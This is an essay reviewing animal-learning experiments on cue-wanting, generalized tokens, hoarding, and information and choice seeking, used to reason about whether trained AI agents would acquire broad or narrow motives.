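The best-known case of a cue that leads an animal to lose food is the Williams and Williams experiment, in which pigeons pecked at a lit disc even though pecking turned it off and cancelled the grain. Later results vary. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014) reports that some pigeons keep pecking at a substantial rate while others learn to hold back and collect most of the grain. Sanabria and colleagues saw much less pecking than Williams and Williams did, though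 their procedure differed slightly in that the light stayed on after a peck. Lesaint and colleagues could reproduce both results with a single model by assuming that one study had mostly sign-tracking pigeons and the other mostly goal-tracking ones. They set the model's parameters by hand to match the data, so the fit shows that this explanation is possible but doesn't test it.

In an experiment by Schwartz and Williams, reported in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, pecking a red disc cancelled a pigeon's grain, while pecking a white disc made no difference. The researchers matched how often grain came on white trials to how often the bird earned it on red trials, so that the two colours would be equally good signs of food. The pigeons were sensitive to the different effects of pecking the two discs, but they still pecked the red one.

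Williams and Williams also gave the birds a second disc that they could peck without losing anything. Birds that had been unable to stop pecking could move their pecks to the harmless disc. Their attraction could therefore shift to another light that came on at about the same time, so its target was slightly wider than one particular object, though still local.

Persistence under such a rule doesn't prove that an animal wants the cue. Lewon and Domjan describe a dog named Vicki that kept salivating at a signal for 800 trials, even though salivating cancelled her food. Nobody would conclude that she wanted to salivate. In an experiment by Hershberger, chicks could reach food they saw only by running away from it, and they failed to learn to do so. The pigeons' pecks may also be partly automatic.

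Hearst and Jenkins put pigeons in a box about six feet long, with a light at one end and the grain feeder in the middle, about three feet from the light. The grain was available for only a few seconds after the light went off. A bird could have waited at the feeder, but many walked to the light, pecked it and then hurried back, often too late to get all of the grain. A walk of several feet is harder to dismiss as a reflex, though the light was in view the whole time and may have drawn the birds toward it.

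### A better signal or more food

A stronger test has the animal choose before any signal appears. Jessica Stagner and Thomas Zentall published such a test, using pigeons, in 2010. The first option gave a pigeon a 20% chance of seeing a colour that always led to food and an 80% chance of seeing a colour that never did. The second option showed it one of two other colours, each of which led to food half the time. *Inhibition and paradoxical choice* describes a version in which the pigeon chooses with a single peck and the signal then lasts 30 seconds.

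The pigeons preferred the first option, which occasionally gave them a signal that food was certain. A hundred choices of it brought about 20 helpings of food, while a hundred choices of the second option brought about 50, so they gave up more than half of the food they could have had.

The bird chooses before the winning colour appears, so this preference can't be an automatic reaction to that colour. If each signal were worth exactly the food it predicts, the first option would be worth 0.2 and the second 0.5. To explain the choice, we have to suppose that the good signal counts for more than the food it predicts, or that the bad signal counts for too little.

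The result could also count against the view that wants are narrow. The bird learns immediately whether food is coming if it picks the first option, but not if it picks the second. Pigeons may therefore be seeking information, which is one of the most widely useful means to other goals. The bird can't use the information in this experiment, but an acquired drive for information would persist even then. Deciding between these readings would take an experiment that offered the same birds useless information of an unfamiliar kind.

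### Cues that often fail

Heck and colleagues report that making a cue less reliable usually makes it more attractive. When food follows only half of the presentations, chosen at random, animals of several species approach the cue more vigorously and persistently than when food always follows. Varying the gap between trials has a similar effect. When the cue is a lever, many rats that would otherwise not have been sign-trackers shift towards sign-tracking. Goal-tracking tends to weaken under the same conditions, at least when the cue is a light or a tone.

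The effect can last. Rats that started their training with very uncertain rewards kept responding more strongly to the cue, regardless of the recent odds of reward. In another study, pigeons that had learned with uncertain rewards also pecked more at a new cue that replaced the old one.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts that a cue followed by reward half the time will end with a lower value than one always followed by reward. The theory of incentive salience, as Heck and colleagues understand it, would also predict less attraction. They discuss several possible explanations for why attraction does not weaken as predicted. Dopamine may keep responding because the animal can never fully predict the reward. Uncertainty may be mildly stressful and so prompt extra effort. Or the animal may be exploring to find out what the cue means. Heck and colleagues suspect that more than one of these contributes.

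Given a choice, animals almost always take a certain reward over an uncertain one. Yet a rat may attack an unreliable lever more vigorously than a reliable one, even though it prefers the reliable food. An animal's vigour and its choices can favour different options, which is a reason not to use either alone to measure what it wants.

Mill and Skinner held that a thing becomes attractive because it is so often useful. In these experiments, the cue became more attractive as it predicted food less reliably, so attraction need not rise with usefulness. This doesn't refute their account, because they meant the number of purposes a thing serves, not how reliably it serves one of them.

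### Fixing a want with a laser

The experiments so far vary the cue or its link to the reward. In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) instead changed brain activity to make rats want one thing and ignore another. They used a virus to make neurons in the central amygdala, a small region involved in both fear and desire, respond to light. A laser could then activate these neurons through an implanted optical fibre. Control rats received a virus that did not make the neurons respond to the laser.

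Rats could poke one hole for sugar or another for an injection of cocaine. For some rats the laser came on whenever they earned sugar, and for others whenever they earned cocaine. By the fourth day, the rats took the reward that came with the laser 87% of the time, whichever reward it was. Control rats took it 49% of the time, showing no real preference. When only one hole was available, the rats with working stimulation started poking after about 3 seconds if it was the laser hole and about 97 seconds if it was the other. They also nibbled the laser hole more, much as sign-trackers gnaw a lever.

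In a second experiment, the target was a metal rod that stuck out of the chamber wall and was wrapped in electrified wire. The laser came on whenever a rat was within two centimetres of the rod. Control rats touched it once or twice, then kept as far away as they could, and many kicked bedding over it, which is how rats defend themselves against a threat. The stimulated rats flinched at each shock but soon returned to hover over the rod, sniff it and even chew it. They received an average of five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third.

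This looks like wanting by the tests researchers use for levers. When a block hid the rod, all five stimulated rats in that test climbed over the block, about five times each in 15 minutes. In another chamber, stimulated rats poked into a hole more than three times as often to hear a sound that had accompanied the rod as to hear a sound from their home cage.

The shock seems to have been part of what made the rod attractive. Two results count against the simpler explanation that the laser felt good and the rats put up with the shocks to get it. When the rats could get the laser on its own by touching a metal spout, only 7 of 29 made much use of it. And when the researchers swapped the rod for a nearly identical dummy that gave the laser but no shock, the stimulated rats touched it no more than control rats did.

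Warlow and colleagues suggest that the target must already activate the brain's motivational circuits, whether positively or negatively, and that the stimulation then amplifies this activity and fixes it on that target. In their view, a dummy rod or a block of wood activates these circuits too weakly for this to happen. They also point out that wanting an object that hurts differs from wanting to be hurt. The rats sometimes held a paw back from the rod as if to avoid the shock, so they may have wanted the rod as an object, as sign-trackers want the lever. In a third situation, where rats could neither avoid the shock nor tell where it came from, the same stimulation made them more fearful.

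When the researchers switched the laser off, the attraction faded quickly. Every rat touched the rod at least once, but seven of the eight approached and touched it less than half as often as the day before, and the rats began to kick bedding at it.

Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, repeated the rod experiment and asked which neurons were responsible. Activating only those with D1 dopamine receptors worked as well as activating all types. Activating two other types, one with D2 receptors and one that releases the stress-related chemical CRF, produced no attraction to the rod. The average numbers of shocks were:

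| Neurons activated | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4, laser off | Day 5, laser on again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 16.1 | 12.3 | 13.3 | 3.0 | 11.2 |
| D1 only | 14.8 | 14.0 | 14.6 | 2.1 | 11.5 |

Control rats received 3.2 shocks on the first day and 0.6 on the third. The stimulated rats were again not attracted to a dummy rod. This time about 60% of them worked for the laser alone, which makes it a more plausible motive than before. But the rats that did not work for it still took about 14 shocks a day from the rod, compared with 17 for the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. All of them could also have received the laser without pain by sitting close to the rod without touching it, but none did.

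The choice between sugar and cocaine matters more than the rod to the dispute about general and local wants. Rats with the same needs and options pursued different rewards depending on which one the laser had accompanied. *Corticotropin releasing factor (CRF) systems* reports an even purer case, in which the two options were identical doses of cocaine. Rats came to prefer the dose paired with stimulation of CRF neurons by four to one, although most also worked a little for the stimulation itself.

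The target cannot be completely arbitrary. Besides the failure with neutral objects, *Encoding and context-dependent control of reward consumption within the central nucleus of the amygdala* found that stimulation shifted rats' choices between drinks such as alcohol and sugar water, but that the effect depended on which drinks they already preferred. The laser stimulation is also artificial, and the rod soon lost most of its appeal without it. The rod experiments show how sharply wanting can narrow, but they are weak evidence that such narrow wants outlast the training that produced them, as the proxy attachments Turner and Byrnes describe would have to.

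### A pull that follows one need

The rats that suddenly sought the salt-water lever once they craved salt show another kind of narrowness. In Robinson and Berridge (2013), *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, one lever signalled salt water, another signalled sugar water, and a third signalled nothing. On the day of the craving, the rats pressed the salt lever more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever did not change, and they continued to ignore the third lever. Some days later, when their salt levels were back to normal, the salt lever lost most of its appeal again. The craving therefore increased the rats' wanting only for the cue connected with what they lacked, not for levers or reward cues in general.

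This happened equally in rats that an ordinary lever test had classed as sign-trackers and in those it had classed as goal-trackers. The water went straight into their mouths, so they had no cup to wait at, and the lever was the only obvious thing to approach.

Animals don't always adjust so readily. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* contrasts this result with an experiment in which thirsty rats could press a lever associated with sugar water or pull a chain associated with food pellets. Only rats that had tasted both rewards while thirsty favoured the lever. The others apparently hadn't learned that sugar water is especially good to a thirsty rat.

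The salt lever fits Skinner's claim that a signal for a single reward works only when the animal needs that reward. If he was right, a cue paired with salt, sugar and water would have kept some of its appeal on all of these days, but the experiment did not include one.

### A general disposition with local targets

The tendency to want cues seems to be a fairly stable trait of the animal that carries over from one reward to another. According to Haight and Flagel, rats that approach a cue for food also approach a cue for drugs. These rats tend to be more impulsive, and in some studies they were quicker to start taking cocaine. Cues are also more likely to bring them back to it after a break, even when this has bad consequences. The trait has limits, though, since Meyer and colleagues found that a rat's response to the lever didn't predict how hard it would work for a tone.

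A shared disposition can make learners want the same thing whether or not it is useful to them. In the stock that Roughley and Killcross used, nearly every rat comes to pursue the lever. Rats trained with food and rats trained with cocaine can also end up pursuing the same kind of object. Pursuing the lever gets them nothing, so this is not a convergent drive, though it could look like one if we saw only that learners with different rewards had come to want the same thing. The rats converge because they share an interest in things they can gnaw and because laboratories use similar equipment.

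Artificial agents could likewise share an attachment to something useless if their developers use similar networks, training methods and test software. Finding the same want in many agents would therefore not be enough to show that they had acquired a drive for a general means. They would also have to want the means in unfamiliar forms, as in the earlier test, and not want equally conspicuous things that are useless.

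The standard chamber can't provide that evidence because it contains nothing general to want, and the more elaborate experiments have the same limitation. Warlow and colleagues offered two rewards, but each had its own hole, and nothing the rats could obtain led to both. Robinson and Berridge used three levers, each with a single meaning. Meyer and colleagues compared two cues for one food.

These experiments are therefore strong evidence against the idea that animals come to want things in proportion to how useful they are. They provide much less evidence about whether animals would want a generally useful thing more than a local cue. The rats that poked their noses into a hole to hear a tone might have worked harder for it if it had also brought them water when they were thirsty, but none of these experiments tested such a tone.

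## Whether animals come to want tokens that buy many things

Tokens that a pigeon can earn and trade for either food or water are something like money. Skinner expected such tokens to work as a reward more of the time than tokens that can be traded only for food. Researchers can test this by requiring the same amount of work to earn each of two kinds of token and varying what each can be traded for.

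In 1936, John Wolfe gave chimpanzees yellow poker chips that bought water and black ones that bought peanuts, as DeFulio, Yankelevitz and colleagues (2014) recount in *Generalized Conditioned Reinforcement with Pigeons in a Token Economy*. Three chimpanzees went 16 hours without food or without water, switching every two days, and all three generally chose the chips for whatever they lacked. Other chimpanzees did so even more clearly after going 24 hours without one and being given some of the other just before the test.

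This looks like planning, but it could also be cue-wanting, since the rats' attraction to the salt lever also changed with their needs. Either way, how much the chimpanzees wanted a chip depended on what it bought. But Wolfe had no chip that bought both food and water, so he could not test whether chimpanzees want a chip more when it buys more things.

Most later researchers also used tokens that bought only one kind of reward. ABAI's *Token Reinforcement* mentions rats that pressed levers for marbles, which bought food. In the recent study *Inhibitory Control, Shifting, and Working Memory Updating Domains form Cognitive Phenotypes*, monkeys filled a bar on a screen with green tokens, which earned them water.

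### A token for food or water

DeFulio and colleagues put six pigeons in a chamber with a food panel at one end and a water panel at the other, half a metre apart. When a pigeon pecked the right key, it earned a token, which was a small lamp lit high on the wall. Green tokens bought grain, red tokens bought water, and white tokens bought either. The bird had to peck another key a set number of times before it could trade in its tokens one by one.

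In the first comparison, the birds had all the grain they wanted at home but got their water in the sessions. In some parts of a session they worked at the food panel, where they could earn green or white tokens, and in others they worked at the water panel, where they could earn red or white ones. Each token took one peck to earn.

At the food panel, the birds earned about twice as many white tokens as green ones, then usually crossed the chamber and exchanged them for water. DeFulio and colleagues concede that this may be weak evidence of the white tokens' appeal, since thirsty birds had no other way to get water from that side.

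The water panel provides a better test, because red and white tokens could be exchanged for water there at the same rate. The birds earned an average of 3.65 white tokens for every red one. Individual ratios ranged from about ten white tokens per red one to about one white token for every three red ones, and four of the six birds tended to favour white.

This result is the most favourable to Skinner, but the birds may have preferred white tokens because they were more conspicuous rather than because they were more widely useful. A white token lit a lamp on each panel at once, while a red one lit a lamp on the water panel only.

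How much the birds valued the white tokens depended on their needs. They spent 92% of the tokens on water while water was scarce. When the researchers restricted food instead, the birds spent nearly all of the tokens on food.

### What happened when prices changed

In another experiment, DeFulio and colleagues changed the number of pecks needed to earn each token. When every token took one peck, the birds as a group had no consistent preference, which weakens the case for a general liking for white tokens. When the food and water tokens took more pecks, the birds earned fewer of them and more white ones. When the white tokens took more pecks, the birds mostly switched to the food and water tokens. Economists call this substitution, as when people buy more tea because the price of coffee has risen.

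Demand for the white tokens seemed to fall less than demand for the others as prices rose. The paper divides the percentage change in tokens earned by the percentage change in price, and by this measure the white tokens did better in all 11 comparisons. But the measure is misleading for the conditions in which food was scarce, because the price of white tokens rose to 100 pecks there, while the price of the others rose only to 25. A bird that stops earning a token altogether scores about −0.04 if the price has risen from 1 to 25, and about −0.01 if it has risen from 1 to 100. Most scores in those conditions are close to one of these two values.

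The plainer evidence is that hungry birds stopped earning food and water tokens when each took 25 pecks, but in some cases the requirement had to rise to as many as 100 pecks before their earning of white tokens fell as much. Even this has a simple explanation for part of each session. A hungry bird at the water panel could get food only by earning white tokens, so it had good reason to peck more for them.

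DeFulio and colleagues call their study the first to show a lasting effect of a generalized conditioned reinforcer in laboratory animals. Earlier attempts had used brief signals and found weak effects that soon faded. They acknowledge that only one thing was scarce at a time in their own study, so the white tokens worked rather like tokens for that one thing. Money is useful in a different way, because its owner may need food today and a coat tomorrow.

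### Food tokens win

Tan and Hackenberg (2015), in *Pigeons' Demand and Preference for Specific and Generalized Conditioned Reinforcers*, compared the tokens over a much wider range of prices. Six new pigeons earned tokens, which were flashing squares on a touchscreen. A green square bought food and a red one bought water. When a bird pecked a white square, a green and a red square appeared beside it, and the bird chose between them.

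The price of a token started at one peck and rose in steps towards 1,500. Tan and Hackenberg fitted a curve to the number of tokens each bird earned:

log Q = log Q₀ + k · (e^(−α·Q₀·C) − 1)

Q is the number of tokens earned at price C, and Q₀ is the number at the lowest price. The constant k sets the range of the curve, and α sets how quickly demand falls as the price rises. They also used the curve to calculate the price at which a bird does the most total work. Up to that price, the bird makes up for increases by pecking more, but beyond it the bird cuts back so much that its total work falls.

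They then ran a different test in which the price rose after every reward within a session, and recorded the last price each bird was willing to pay. The averages were:

| Measure | Food token | General token | Water token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number earned at the lowest price (fitted) | 721 | 1,009 | 91 |
| α, in millionths (lower means steadier demand) | 5.2 | 8.6 | 18.3 |
| Price at which total work peaks (rescaled) | 331 | 215 | 99 |
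| Last price paid when prices rose within a session | 280 | 207 | 214 |

The rescaling in the third row adjusts for differences in how many tokens birds earn when each token takes little work. By that measure, demand was clearly strongest for food tokens, then general tokens, then water tokens. General tokens came first only at the lowest work requirement, when the birds could use them for both food and water. The differences in the last row varied too much between birds to be statistically significant.

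If animals want a token more when it buys more things, general tokens should have come first throughout, but the comparison was slightly biased against them. The birds always learned about the general tokens, which were white, last, because they first had to learn what the green and red tokens bought. Spending a white token also took an extra peck. The birds had free water at home when they worked for food tokens, and free food when they worked for water tokens. They had neither when they worked for general tokens, so they had to divide their effort between eating and drinking.

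A final test removed this last difference by offering the tokens in pairs, with food and water available only during the sessions. The birds preferred food tokens to general ones and general ones to water tokens. They spent most of their general tokens on water when the alternative was a food token, and on food when it was a water token.

A bird that planned would do much the same. If it wanted food, it would earn a green token and save a peck, and if it wanted water, it would earn a white one. If the white token also had some appeal of its own, the bird should sometimes have earned it and exchanged it for food even when green tokens were available. This did happen, but only when tokens took few pecks to earn. One extra peck hardly matters when a token takes several hundred, so any preference for the token that buys more things should have shown up most easily when tokens took many pecks.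 However, pigeons tend to strongly favour whichever of two such options takes fewer pecks, and this could have hidden a weak preference.

### Free food and worthless tokens

The view that general means become ends depends most on whether an animal keeps collecting tokens when it lacks nothing, or when the tokens no longer buy anything. Andrade and Hackenberg tested both with four of DeFulio's pigeons in *Substitution Effects in a Generalized Token Economy with Pigeons* (2017).

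The birds could choose between food tokens and white tokens at one panel and, at the same time, between water tokens and white tokens at the other. When each token took five pecks, three birds earned mostly white tokens and the fourth earned mostly food and water tokens. When both kinds of token at the food panel took ten times as many pecks, or twenty times for one bird, the birds earned white tokens at the water panel and crossed over to spend them on food.

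Andrade and Hackenberg count five of six birds as preferring general tokens across this study and DeFulio's, although the earlier paper describes the preferences as mixed. They suggest the other lights that came on with a white token may have made it more attractive, and the birds' preferences may have carried over from earlier training.

When food and water were available only in the sessions, the birds earned an average of 236 tokens a session. When the researchers made both freely available at home, the average fell to 44. The birds spent those tokens too, nearly all on food, so they may have wanted only a little food now and then.

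The researchers then let the birds earn tokens that bought nothing. Pecking for tokens fell to a low rate within a few sessions, whether or not food and water were free at home. In the last condition, pecking still led to food and water but the token lamps stayed dark, and the birds pecked at 78% of their previous rate. Most of the pecking therefore didn't depend on the tokens, although other lights still signaled that food or water was coming.

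These pigeons seem to have been much less persistent with worthless tokens than other pigeons were with a lit disc, which they kept pecking even though pecking lost them grain. But the disc was still followed by grain whenever a bird managed not to peck it, while the worthless tokens never led to anything. A fair comparison would make a local cue and a general token worthless in the same way and test which one the animals gave up first.

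Pigeons do save tokens, which might be mistaken for hoarding. In an earlier part of DeFulio's study, the birds could trade in their tokens at any time but had to peck up to 100 times before they could start spending. The more pecks they had to make, the more tokens they collected first, much as people who live far from a shop buy more on each trip.

In the newest study of this kind, *Behavioral economic analysis of pigeons' token accumulation and reinforcer demand* (2026), Wan and colleagues also found that saving depended on how much work the pigeons had to do to earn tokens and to start spending them. Giving the birds free tokens made less difference. These tokens bought only food, so the study is evidence about saving rather than about whether animals come to want tokens that buy many things.

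### Working for a light on a full stomach

An older experiment comes closer to showing that an animal can want a general token when it lacks nothing. Lubinski and MacCorquodale (1984), in *"Symbolic Communication" Between Two Pigeons*, put two birds on opposite sides of a clear partition. One bird saw a letter and had to peck the matching colour (R for red, for example), which its partner needed to earn grain. If the first bird was right, a light began to flash on its side. The light was a kind of general token, because the bird could peck for either food or water while the light flashed.

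For 30 days, the first bird was tested hungry and thirsty one day and fully fed and watered the next. On the days when it was full, the researchers also disconnected its food and water keys, so it could not use the flashing light to get either. The bird still made an average of 19 matches per session, 79% of them correct, compared with 49 when it was hungry and thirsty. Sometimes it pecked the disconnected keys, and sometimes it just watched the light until the flashing stopped.

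The partner may have been a large part of the reason, because it paced and pecked at the partition whenever the full bird was slow. When the researchers put a screen between the birds, the full bird kept matching at first, but less and less. In its ninth and tenth sessions with the screen, it sat on the floor facing away from the keys. It started matching again when the researchers removed the screen, though it averaged only six matches a session on days when it was full.

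The light also regained its value every other day, when it led to food and water again. There was no second light that had led only to food, so we can't tell whether leading to both made any difference. Rats that are not hungry also gnaw a lever that signals a single kind of pellet.

Lubinski and Thompson (1987), in *An Animal Model of the Interpersonal Communication of Interoceptive (Private) States*, found that three more pigeons would work for such a light on a full stomach. These birds had learned to peck a letter that showed which drug they had received. Each test lasted only five exchanges and came every third or fourth day, so the birds had little chance to learn that the light no longer brought a reward on those days.

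An animal can evidently go on wanting a token, though less, for a while after it has had enough of everything the token buys. Little of this wanting remained over the longer periods that Andrade and Hackenberg studied.

### Coins that animals treat as food

The animals that behaved most like misers had coins that bought only food. Keller and Marian Breland ran a business training animals for shows and advertisements, and had worked with more than 6,000 animals of 38 species by 1961. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes how they taught a raccoon to put coins in a metal box for food. The raccoon was reluctant to let go of a single coin and rubbed it against the inside of the box. When it had two, it spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. It got no food for this, yet the habit grew worse, and the Brelands had to give up their planned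 display of a raccoon with a piggy bank.

Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a bank and got food for every four or five they delivered. They worked quickly at first, but after some weeks or months they began to drop the coins on the way, push them along the ground with their snouts and toss them in the air. One pig eventually took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and didn't earn enough food. Making the pigs hungrier made this worse, and the same thing happened with pig after pig.

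The Brelands called this instinctive drift, because the animals had slipped from what they had learned into their species' ways of finding and preparing food. Rubbing and dipping can strip the shell from a crayfish, and pigs dig for food with their snouts. Some chickens dragged plastic capsules into their cage and pounded them on the floor, although they earned food only for pecking the capsules off a slide.

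Later experimenters explained such behaviour as sign-tracking, since the coin comes before food just as the lever does. Robert Boakes and colleagues tested this in 1978 with rats that traded ball bearings for food or water. According to Behaviorist Book Club's *A study of misbehavior*, the rats took longer to hand over bearings for food than for water, and longer with nylon bearings than with metal ones. If the bearing becomes a signal for food, a rat will tend to mouth and hold it like food, which interferes with trading it. In 1982 William Timberlake and colleagues found that rats also seized and chewed bearings that rolled past before food arrived, even though they didn't have to touch them.

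So the raccoon's coins were a local cue that attracted it because of one kind of reward and the habits of its species. A planner would have let go of them at once. Hoarding can therefore be misleading evidence, because someone who saw only the raccoon clutching its coins might conclude that it had come to value money.

The form of the token may also explain why the pigeons in the token experiments were so practical. DeFulio's tokens were lamps on a wall, which the birds never handled. Lamps may attract animals less than coins do, just as the tone attracted them less than the lever. Coins that a raccoon could trade for food, water or a warm nest might hold its attention even when it needed none of these, but nobody in these studies tested this.

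### Money in people

*Evaluation of Generalized and Specific Token Reinforcement* (Traxler, 2018) compared three kinds of token, which people could exchange for salty snacks, for food and drinks from a small marketplace, or for money on a gift card. The more things a token could buy, the more often participants chose it and the harder they worked for it. This fits Skinner's prediction, but people would also do this if they simply worked out what each token could buy. The experiment doesn't show whether they would keep wanting the tokens once they could no longer exchange them.

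In *Money as Tool, Money as Drug* (2006), the psychologists Stephen Lea and Paul Webley reviewed research on why people want money. If money is only a tool, people want it for what they can get with it. But money might also act like a drug, triggering motives that evolved for another purpose without providing the benefit they evolved to secure. They concluded that the tool account can't explain some of the ways people treat money, and that the drug account is needed as well.

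This would make money partly an end in itself, as Mill thought. Mill attributed its attraction to the many desires it helps to satisfy, but Lea and Webley suggested that it draws on human instincts for trading and for playing with objects. If they are right, the miser's attachment to money comes partly from instinct, as the raccoon's behavior did, and a learner without those instincts might never want money for itself, even after buying many things with it.

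## Whether training a network resembles an animal's learning or its evolution

If people's attachment to money draws partly on instinct, other broad motives may also come from evolution rather than from learning. Animals behave as though they have such motives. They seek information they can't use, they often prefer having options to having none, and some species store food long before they need it. A rat's attraction to its lever is much narrower. If animals inherit their broad motives and learn their narrow ones, a forecast of networks' motives depends on whether training is more like evolution or more like learning.

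### Wanting to know in advance

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, tested whether two macaque monkeys would seek information that did not affect their reward. In each trial, a monkey chose between two coloured targets by looking at one. A shape then appeared for just over two seconds, after which the monkey got either a large drink of water (about 1 ml) or a tiny one (0.04 ml). The two sizes were equally likely whichever target it chose, but the shape showed which drink was coming only if the monkey had chosen the informative colour. Within days, one monkey was choosing that colour about 80% of the time and the other almost always.

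The monkeys might have used the warning to get their mouths ready. In a second version, another shape always showed the size of the drink 1.5 seconds in advance, so the choice only affected how early they found out. They still preferred to know sooner. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched to the newly informative one. The team also recorded 47 neurons that appeared to release dopamine. These neurons responded to the size of the drink and also tended to fire more at the target that signalled information was coming.

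The monkeys may have wanted information, or they may have wanted something narrower. Suppose the large drink is worth 1 and the small one 0. If each shape is worth exactly the drink it predicts, the informative shapes are worth 0.5 on average, and so is the meaningless one. But if the shape that predicts the large drink is worth 1.2, the informative shapes average 0.6. A monkey could then choose the informative colour because it wanted to see that shape, which would make this another case of cue-wanting. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka leave both explanations open. Anselme (2024), in *Differences in paradoxical choice*, notes a similar ambiguity when pigeons and starlings give up food for a more informative signal.

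The preference also has limits. *Hungry pigeons prefer sooner rare food over later likely food* found that hungry birds cared more about getting food early than about learning early whether it would come.

If monkeys want information, they probably don't learn this from reward alone. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka point out that standard models of reward learning give information no value, and that agents using one popular form of temporal-difference learning avoid it. They suggest that animals value information because signals that come before rewards help them learn much faster. *Seeking motivation and reward* (2022) proposes that the brain has a system that motivates animals to gather information, since animals that can anticipate events are more likely to survive. Rigoli counts curiosity among people's innate motives because very young children seek novelty and surprise even when they gain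 nothing else by it.

None of this proves that the monkeys inherited the preference, because they were adults who had spent years in a world where it usually helps to know what is coming. A better test would be to raise animals where advance information never helps and see whether they seek it anyway.

### Wanting a choice

Catania (1975), in *Freedom and knowledge*, gave pigeons two white keys to peck. Every so often, a peck on one lit up two more keys, either of which could bring food, while a peck on the other lit up only one. The birds pecked more on the key that led to a choice. Goldsmith (2013), in *Choosing to Choose*, got the same result with hens.

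In *Preference for Free Choice Over Forced Choice in Pigeons*, Catania and Sagvolden (1980) lit four keys in both the free-choice and forced-choice conditions, so that a preference could not be due to the number of lit keys. Only the green keys could bring food. The free choice had three green keys and one red, and the forced choice had one green and three red. The pigeons consistently preferred the free choice, but it also showed them three signals of food instead of one, so they may simply have been drawn to the green keys.

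*Free-choice preference when one alternative is rarely or never chosen* (Catania, de Souza and Ono, 2005) tested whether pigeons would value an option they hardly ever used. A green key brought food after 20 seconds, a yellow key brought it after 40, and a red key never did. The pigeons could work for a green and yellow pair or for a green and red pair. With either pair, they pecked green almost exclusively and got all their food from it. All five still shifted towards the pair with yellow, though in one the shift soon faded.

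The effect was about as large as a preference for 52.5 rewards an hour over 47.5. The yellow key had earlier come before food and the red one had not, so yellow may have had some appeal of its own. If each key added its own appeal, the preference should grow with the number of options, but Catania, de Souza and Ono cite earlier findings that it doesn't reliably do so. They think the same findings make it harder to argue that pigeons learn the preference because having options has paid off.

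A newer experiment casts doubt on whether pigeons prefer to have a choice. In *The freedom to choose may be an artifact of a preference* (2026), food followed half of the final choices, whatever the pigeon did. Of 11 pigeons, three preferred to have a choice, seven were roughly indifferent, and one preferred not to. Two of the three that preferred a choice also strongly favoured a key in one place, so they may only have wanted access to that key.

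The evidence from monkeys is somewhat stronger, but it also points more towards learning. Suzuki found in 1999 that long-tailed macaques chose the free-choice option more often when it contained more of the alternatives they preferred. In a later experiment, 11 capuchin and rhesus monkeys had to complete four computer tasks and could either choose the order or let the computer set it at random. All of them came to prefer choosing, but only after hundreds of rounds. When the computer instead repeated the order a monkey had last picked, fewer monkeys preferred to choose. Much of the appeal of choice therefore seems to come from getting what one would have chosen.

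In *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* (2023), participants preferred to choose for themselves even when they could pick the worse option by mistake and would otherwise have been given the better one. Catania and Sagvolden thought that pigeons could either learn such a preference or inherit it, and later work has not settled which.

### Storing food

Food hoarding is clearer evidence of inheritance. In the mid-twentieth century, the zoologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt raised red squirrels alone in bare cages on liquid food, so they had never handled a nut or dug in soil. When he gave the squirrels nuts, they tried to bury them in the hard floor. They scratched at it, pushed the nuts down with their snouts and made covering movements with their paws, although there was nothing to cover the nuts with. They can't have learned this from reward, because burying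 food had never brought them a reward.

Experience can still change how much an animal hoards. In 1941 the psychologist Joseph McVicker Hunt reported that rats that had gone hungry soon after weaning hoarded about two and a half times as many pellets as their littermates when food became scarce again months later.

Hoarding is broadly useful because it provides food on any day when there is none to find. But the squirrels inherited a specific way of handling nuts rather than a general desire for resources, and they handled nuts this way even on a floor where it achieved nothing.

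### What selection over many lives can favour

Evolution should tend to favour motives broader than an attraction to a lever. An inherited attraction to a particular tree or water hole would help only descendants that lived near it, while knowing what is coming or having food in reserve helps almost anywhere. In the earlier example of an agent learning many tasks, a shared resource gained most of the credit when the local cues differed from task to task. Local cues also differ from one animal's life to another, and selection acts across a very large number of lives.

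Genes also have little room for detail. The genome's instructions for the human brain take up about 7.5 megabytes, according to an estimate that Byrnes has discussed. A network with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200,000 megabytes. The genome can't list every object an animal will meet, so it has to rely on things that any brain can detect early in life, such as sweetness, pain or surprise.

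Competition is another reason to expect broad motives. *The Selfish Machine* suggests that even alien life would plausibly share humans' hunger for dominance and power if natural selection had produced it, because selection is so competitive. AI optimists reply that the comparison with machines fails on exactly this point.

One hypothesis is that selection over many lives produces broad motives, and learning within one life adds attachments to local cues. If so, agents trained on different tasks should share some broad motives if training resembles selection, but each should mainly become attached to things in its own training if it resembles learning within a lifetime. The evidence that selection produces the broad motives is mixed, since hoarding is clearly inherited but a preference for choice may not be.

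### The case for lifetime learning

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes argues that training a network is more like an animal's learning over its lifetime than like its evolution. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. The comparison with evolution is tempting because a training algorithm gradually edits a program, such as one that plays *Pac-Man*, much as evolution edited the brain. In that comparison, the finished network corresponds to a brain.

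Byrnes thinks comparing training to evolution is misleading because a brain is a learning algorithm. He expects AGI to be one too, and he expects people to write it, since people rather than automated searches invented all the well-known learning algorithms. Programmers would then design the learning algorithm, as evolution did for animals, and training would correspond to the learning an animal does during its life.

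*New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety* traces all human desires, even those for justice and compassion, directly or indirectly to an inborn reward function in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Programmers would write the reward function of a brain-like AI. On this account, an AI would not start with an animal's broad motives unless somebody put them in. Some researchers give agents extra reward for exploring or for learning something new, and such agents could well come to want information whatever their main task is. An agent rewarded only for passing tests would not get this extra reward, and could come to want whatever came just before a pass.

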